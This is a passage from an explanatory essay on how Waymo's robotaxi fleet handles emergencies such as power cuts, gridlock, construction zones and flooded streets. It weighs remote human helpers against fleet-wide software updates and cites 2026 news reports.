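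Hiring more helpers would shorten the wait, but a company would have to pay for people who are idle most of the time. When many machines have the same question, it is more efficient to answer it once and send the answer to all of them, which is roughly what Waymo's update does for power cuts. But a wrong answer could also reach the whole fleet. Each machine would still need to check that the answer fits its own situation, for example that the cross traffic is stopping.

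A response planned for one kind of emergency may not work in the next. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor asked for statewide standards in July, after Waymo cars were involved in gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations. In November, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways, an order that KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links to encounters with construction zones.

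That same week, several Waymo taxis got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams, and the company paused its service there again (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). These incidents may have had different causes from the December backlog, and remote workers may not have been the bottleneck. But a car that has learned to recognise a regional power cut still needs another way to judge whether the water ahead is too deep.
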